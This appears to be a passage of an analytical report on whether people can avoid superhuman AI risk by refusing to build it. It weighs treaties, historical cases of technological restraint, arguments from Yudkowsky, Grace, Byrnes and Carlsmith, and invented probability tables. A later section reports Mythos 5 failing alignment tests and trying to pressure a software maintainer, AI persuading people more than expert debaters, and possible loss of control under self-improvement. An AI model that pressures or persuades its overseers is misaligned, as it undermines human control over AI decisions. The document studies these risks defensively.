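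The larger obstacle to a treaty may be that the leaders do not see the same danger. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). As with rival developers, restraint is unlikely to last if only one side believes in the risk. Xi's remark is weak evidence that China would accept a halt, since a government can favour human control and still want the most powerful AI.

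Other countries have tried to move ahead without the United States and China. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, and nor did Google or Meta. An agreement without the two leading powers cannot stop a superhuman system from being built, though it could give testers and governments practice at working together.

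Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A year is very short for a treaty with inspections, since the negotiations that led to START I took nine years. Governments could agree sooner on something simpler, such as a register of large data centres, which a stricter treaty would also need.

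### Have people turned down powerful technologies before?

AI Impacts studies what it calls *resisted technological temptations*, cases in which people held back from a technology although somebody could have gained from it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace listed examples from medicine, genetics and weapons to argue that such restraint is fairly common. A list of successes cannot show how often restraint fails, but it does help to show what makes restraint easier. This table compares two of Grace's examples and a weapons ban that Scher and colleagues cite with superhuman AI:

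| Technology | Profit from going ahead | Secrecy | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky experiments with recombinant DNA | Small at the time | Low, since scientists wanted to publish | Hard, in ordinary laboratories |
| Biological weapons | None for companies; uncertain military value | High | Hard |
| Blinding laser weapons | Small | High during development | Hard to detect in development, easier in use |
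| Superhuman AI | Enormous | High, and growing | Large training runs are visible; research and internal use are not |

In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, that might create a dangerous microbe. The next year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed on safety guidelines that let most of the work resume but ruled out some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms. The scientists acted before anyone had been hurt, and against their own interest in publishing first. But the general pause lasted only months and hardly any companies had money at stake, so it is a better precedent for a waiting period than for a long halt.

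Biological weapons are a closer parallel to AI because rival states had to trust each other. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and an international treaty banning the weapons took effect in 1975, but it had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Giant data centres are easier to find than hidden germ laboratories, so an AI treaty could have better checks. But the United States lost little by giving up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, and nobody has an equally good substitute for superhuman AI.

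In 1995, governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. This is the best of the three precedents for forbidding something in advance, but armies gave up very little, since they kept their other weapons and could still use lasers for aiming. Scher and colleagues point out that the ban does not try to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. That is tolerable for a weapon that injures people one at a time, but a single test of a misaligned superhuman AI could cause the catastrophe that a ban would be meant to prevent.

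None of the three involved anything like the profits companies expect from AI. The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a closer precedent in that respect. Under it, governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals that companies were already selling for refrigerators and spray cans. The companies could develop replacements and go on selling refrigerators. A treaty on superhuman AI would similarly be easier to accept if narrower AI tools could replace superhuman systems, as Aguirre hopes, but AI companies are investing on the assumption that narrower tools cannot.

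## Does moving the question to the build decision answer the sceptics?

Sceptics could accept the whole case for the build-decision reply and still feel unanswered. People who give the reply usually agree with them that institutions could not restrain a misaligned superhuman AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, for example, calls it "virtually impossible" for humans to regain control once such a system acts against them. But the reply then relies on human institutions to stop every capable developer in the world from building one. The *relocation charge* is the objection that people who give this reply abandon one task as hopeless and replace it with another that may be just as hopeless.

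A government that would lose to a superhuman AI can still close a data centre, so relying on the build decision is not contradictory. The difficulty is that governments would have to prevent development everywhere, for as long as anyone could build such a system. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper that proposes a social contract between humans and AI, calls a freeze on development the safest choice, "but only if it is permanent and universal". *Against racing to AGI* says international cooperation is essential to any acceptable strategy, but does not assess how likely governments are to achieve it. That omission is reasonable in a paper about whether racing is wise, but anyone who relies on the build decision needs to make that assessment.

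### Was alignment ever only a technical problem?

The reply turns much of the alignment problem into a coordination problem, but coordination was always part of the problem. If researchers found a reliable way to align superhuman AI, somebody would still have to make sure every developer used it, even if it was slow and expensive.

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, made this point in an online discussion of Stephen Casper's essay on AI safety as a never-ending institutional struggle. Byrnes argued that to avoid extinction, humanity must do one of two things:

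- never build superhuman AI; or
- find adequate safety practices *and* make sure that everyone relevant follows them.

He thought it would be very hard to never build superhuman AI, and also very hard to find the practices and to get everyone to follow them. He doubted that people could hold off from building it, because the restraint would have to last for ever.

Casper doubted that better alignment was necessary, since he thought existing techniques were probably good enough. He thought people following the best safety practices of their day were very unlikely to cause an AI catastrophe, judging by past wars and engineering disasters. He also worried that progress in alignment would bring powerful AI sooner and make it more useful to people who wanted to do harm.

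Byrnes agreed that people following best practices would probably not be the cause, but did not see this as a reason to stop developing those practices. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses with inadequate precautions even though much safer laboratories exist, but that does not make the safer designs a waste of time. Casper accepted this but complained that the leading AI companies gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified.

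The answer therefore depends mainly on whether adequate safety practices already exist. Casper's question about past disasters is most informative for technologies that engineers understand well. Nobody yet knows what precautions would be adequate for a superhuman system, so a developer could follow the best practices of its day and still cause a catastrophe. Events since the 2025 discussion also count against Casper's argument. Anthropic has invested heavily in alignment, yet the behaviour of Mythos 5 in UK AISI's tests shows that existing techniques don't work reliably even on systems well short of superhuman.

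Some invented numbers show how the parts of Byrnes's argument fit together. If they are independent, then

chance of safety = 1 − (1 − never build) × (1 − practices × compliance)

| What improves | Never build | Adequate practices found | Everyone complies | Chance of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 30% | 30% | 18% |
| Safety practices | 10% | 60% | 30% | 26% |
| Compliance | 10% | 30% | 60% | 26% |
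| Practices and compliance | 10% | 60% | 60% | 42% |
| Chance of never building | 40% | 30% | 30% | 45% |

Better compliance adds about 8 percentage points when safety practices are poor and 16 when they are twice as good, so Casper's institutional work and Byrnes's technical work make each other more valuable. In this example, raising the chance of never building helps most because it doesn't depend on anything else. But that chance may also be the hardest to raise, because developers who agree not to build give up profits they could still make while complying with safety rules.

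The objection that moving the question to the build decision only relocates the problem is partly unfair, because sceptics who would rather solve alignment also need worldwide coordination. However, controlling the build decision requires more coordination than solving alignment does.

### Can humanity just decide not to build?

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argued that institutions could not control the risk at the build decision, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, which lets weaker and weaker groups build dangerous AI. He supposed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the danger. A careful developer that built only weak, safe systems would not help either, because somebody else would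 build a stronger one.

He concluded that someone had to align a system powerful enough to perform a "pivotal act", his term for stopping everyone else from building a dangerous system. His example was burning all the world's graphics chips, which he did not recommend but used to show roughly how much power the task would need. A system that powerful would be dangerous if its developers had made any serious mistake in aligning it.

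Yudkowsky allowed that joint restraint could remove the deadline, but only if hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. By 2025 he and Nate Soares were campaigning for something close to that. His 2022 argument would still apply to a treaty that limited only chips, which is why MIRI's draft treaty also restricts research.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace answered him and others who dismissed restraint. She argued that people worried about AI applied a double standard. They would spend years trying to design a safe superintelligence, a wildly ambitious project, but dismissed slowing down because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

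She also thought that economic pressure to develop a technology was weaker than people assumed. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines, although the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Hardly any countries pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without an explicit agreement between them.

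Coordination does not always require a treaty, either. Grace points out that people around the world eat very little sand, because hardly anyone wants to. If building superhuman AI meant almost certain death, good information might be enough to stop most people from building it, but only if developers recognised the danger. Many of them think the risk is well below 100%.

Grace's best answer to Yudkowsky is probably that even a temporary delay is useful. She suspects people treat such delays as worthless, but one extra year gives researchers time to work and politics time to change. Public opinion can also move quickly, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread. Yudkowsky could accept all this and still say the deadline remains. Grace herself thinks humanity probably won't avoid AGI for ever.

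She also quotes Byrnes, who predicted that an attempt to slow AGI research through regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses like the jobs and cures that research brings. He also expected the attempt to turn AI researchers against the people working on safety. That looks doubtful now that so many employees of AI companies have signed the open letter on pacing AI development. But he has been largely right about regulation so far.

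In April 2026, Grace asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why coordinating a pause should be so hard for the people with the most influence. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all said that AI posed a huge risk, and they were rich, clever and well connected. She wondered what would stop them from agreeing to pause and then approaching China's leader.

Her question was partly tested that September, when the other three executives agreed with Amodei's call to slow down together. Customers soon sued their companies, and no binding limit covers all four. Getting the executives to agree was as easy as Grace had suggested, but turning their statements into a commitment that each could rely on was much harder.

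### What is easier about restraining people?

The people who run AI companies need chips, electricity, staff and money, and courts can fine or imprison them. They are no better at planning than the people who run governments, whereas a misaligned superhuman AI would, by definition, be better at it than any official who tried to stop it.

People can also bargain. An executive who would die in a catastrophe has a reason to accept limits if rivals accept them too, and a government can offer a hesitant country access to chips or a share of the benefits. A misaligned AI that expected to win would have little reason to make a deal, and nobody could be sure it would keep one.

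Perhaps most importantly, people can usually survive a failure of coordination and learn from it. Yudkowsky's main reason for pessimism about alignment is that developers must succeed on the "first critical try", because a serious mistake with a dangerous enough system would kill everyone. By contrast, if inspectors discover a forbidden training run, governments can stop it and tighten the rules. For example, other governments eventually found out about the secret Soviet biological weapons programme and could respond. With AI, they would have that chance only if the limits were well below the dangerous level, because a single breach of a rule that applied only to the final step could be fatal.

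Governments can also make an enormous effort when they are frightened enough. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. The comparison shows that an effort on this scale is physically possible, but the Allies were fighting an enemy they could all see. They also wanted the most powerful weapons they could get, whereas governments restraining AI would have to give some up.

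### Why restraint might still fail

Stopping most attempts to build superhuman AI may not be enough. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* counts dozens of nuclear weapons programmes that states cancelled voluntarily. Those cancellations probably made nuclear war less likely, but nine countries have nuclear weapons today. If a single country's first bomb had been able to destroy the world by accident, the same record would have been a complete failure.

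How soon a defector could succeed depends on its computing power and on how fast algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. He calculates how long a defector would need to catch up with a leader that had paused. This table extends his calculation:

| Defector's share of the leader's computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
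|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |
| 0.1% | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 11.6 years |

These times assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate and that the defector gets every improvement. Progress would probably be slower during a real pause, with fewer people working on AI and less computing power for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith expects a large group of countries to be able to prevent dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts a pause could last decades. He also thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research would itself be frightening.

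Even if everyone complied with a ban, somebody might eventually want to go ahead. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI, describes the Statement on Superintelligence, which about 68,000 people had signed by late 2025. The statement calls for a ban until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. Scientists could not honestly agree to that unless they had solved the alignment problem or knew that somebody had, so the ban would only postpone the problem.

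Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty to allow a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. A permanent ban would avoid the technical problem altogether, but Carlsmith thinks it would be a serious mistake. More importantly, he thinks humanity won't have that option because restraint will be too imperfect.

Carlsmith calls it a mistake because waiting is also dangerous. He roughly estimates that an average person has a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that threats other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, have a 0.1% yearly chance of permanently destroying humanity's future. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, waiting is worthwhile only while each extra year cuts the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to people who care mainly about humanity's long-term future. He thinks safety research could easily achieve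 this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He therefore supports restraint but expects humanity to go ahead eventually.

The approval process could reveal secrets to a rival state. A domestic regulator can examine a company's secrets without competing with it, but if the United States had to show Chinese inspectors why its next system was safe, it might also show them how to build it. Carlsmith considers this a significant barrier to any agreement that allows development to resume.

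A single worldwide project would avoid the competition, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, warns that whoever ran it could gain permanent power over everyone else.

### Does AI already influence the decision?

All the advantages of restraining people depend on people making the decision. If AI systems supply the research, the test results and the arguments, humans could face a capable adversary before anyone builds a superhuman one.

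Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic published it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to let embedded evaluators monitor such figures.

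Leading a research task under human supervision is very different from deciding whether to release a model, but it involves many smaller decisions about what to try next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the judgement of human researchers 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. As staff accept more of Claude's suggestions, it will have more influence over what evidence reaches the board. Even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable.

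AI can also influence decision-makers directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had a neutral chat.

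Members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 percentage points on a 100-point scale, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3. The AI models moved it by about 14. The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but afterwards the debaters still moved opinion by only 9.7 points. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers increased it by 7 pence.

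The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a message and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion increased with the number of factual claims, accurate or not, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

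When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for elections, where campaigns want opinions to last, but less so for go/no-go decisions, because a temporary change of mind can still decide a board member's vote, and some of those decisions are irreversible.

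These experiments are weak evidence about how easily an AI could sway a board. The participants were paid volunteers who talked with the AI for about 14 minutes, and the researchers had told it to persuade them. Directors have more time, more knowledge and colleagues who disagree with them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could influence the people auditing it, but they did not test this. The closest real case is probably Mythos 5's failed attempt to pressure a software maintainer, who was a kind of human gatekeeper.

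A company can reduce the risk fairly simply by limiting the length of AI-written reports, giving directors time to check the claims, and having people with no connection to the model argue against approval. The danger of persuasion is also a reason to prefer fixed limits on computing power to case-by-case judgements, which give a model more chances to persuade people to approve an exception. A model could still persuade people to change a fixed limit.

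If AI comes to do most of the research, these measures may not be enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic's warning that under full recursive self-improvement, misalignment could become "more frequent but less understood" until people lost control. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause, but a pause would be useful only if people chose it while they could still judge the evidence for themselves.

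### When does the reply work?

Much depends on whether restraint lasts longer than the technical problem. Suppose that every year, researchers have a chance *s* of finding a reliable way to build superhuman AI safely. If they do not find it that year, the halt has a chance *f* of collapsing. Then

chance that research succeeds before the halt collapses = *s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

With invented numbers:

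| Situation | Research succeeds each year (*s*) | Halt collapses each year (*f*) | Research succeeds first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable halt, hard problem | 5% | 5% | 51% |
| Research twice as fast | 10% | 5% | 69% |
| Halt twice as durable | 5% | 2.5% | 68% |
| Very hard problem | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| Fragile halt, hard problem | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| Fragile halt, AI speeds up safety research | 30% | 30% | 59% |
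| No safety research | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Doubling the speed of research helps about as much as halving the chance of collapse. A halt without safety research would only delay the catastrophe, unless the halt were permanent or humanity found another way to make the system safe.

Using AI for safety research is attractive if the halt is fragile, and Carlsmith considers it the best use of the time a halt buys. He calls restraint "an especially political problem", so AI workers would probably be better at speeding up research than at making an agreement last. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI capable enough to solve alignment might already be dangerous, and that companies have not published detailed plans for using one. People would also have to check the AI's work before relying on it, because a misaligned AI could offer a convincing but wrong solution.

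The reply fully answers the restraint objection if nobody ever builds superhuman AI, or if every capable developer waits until people can align such a system and verify that they have. It answers the objection for a time if the main developers hold back for some years, inspectors can catch any developer that does not while its systems are still weak enough to stop, and people do not depend on AI to tell them whether to continue. During that time, nobody has to restrain a superhuman AI.

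Moving the question to the build decision does not solve the problem if a capable developer stays outside the agreement, if the halt ends before the safety research has succeeded, or if the people who approve the next system rely on an AI they cannot check. In the last case, they would already need to control a misaligned AI to decide whether to build a stronger one.
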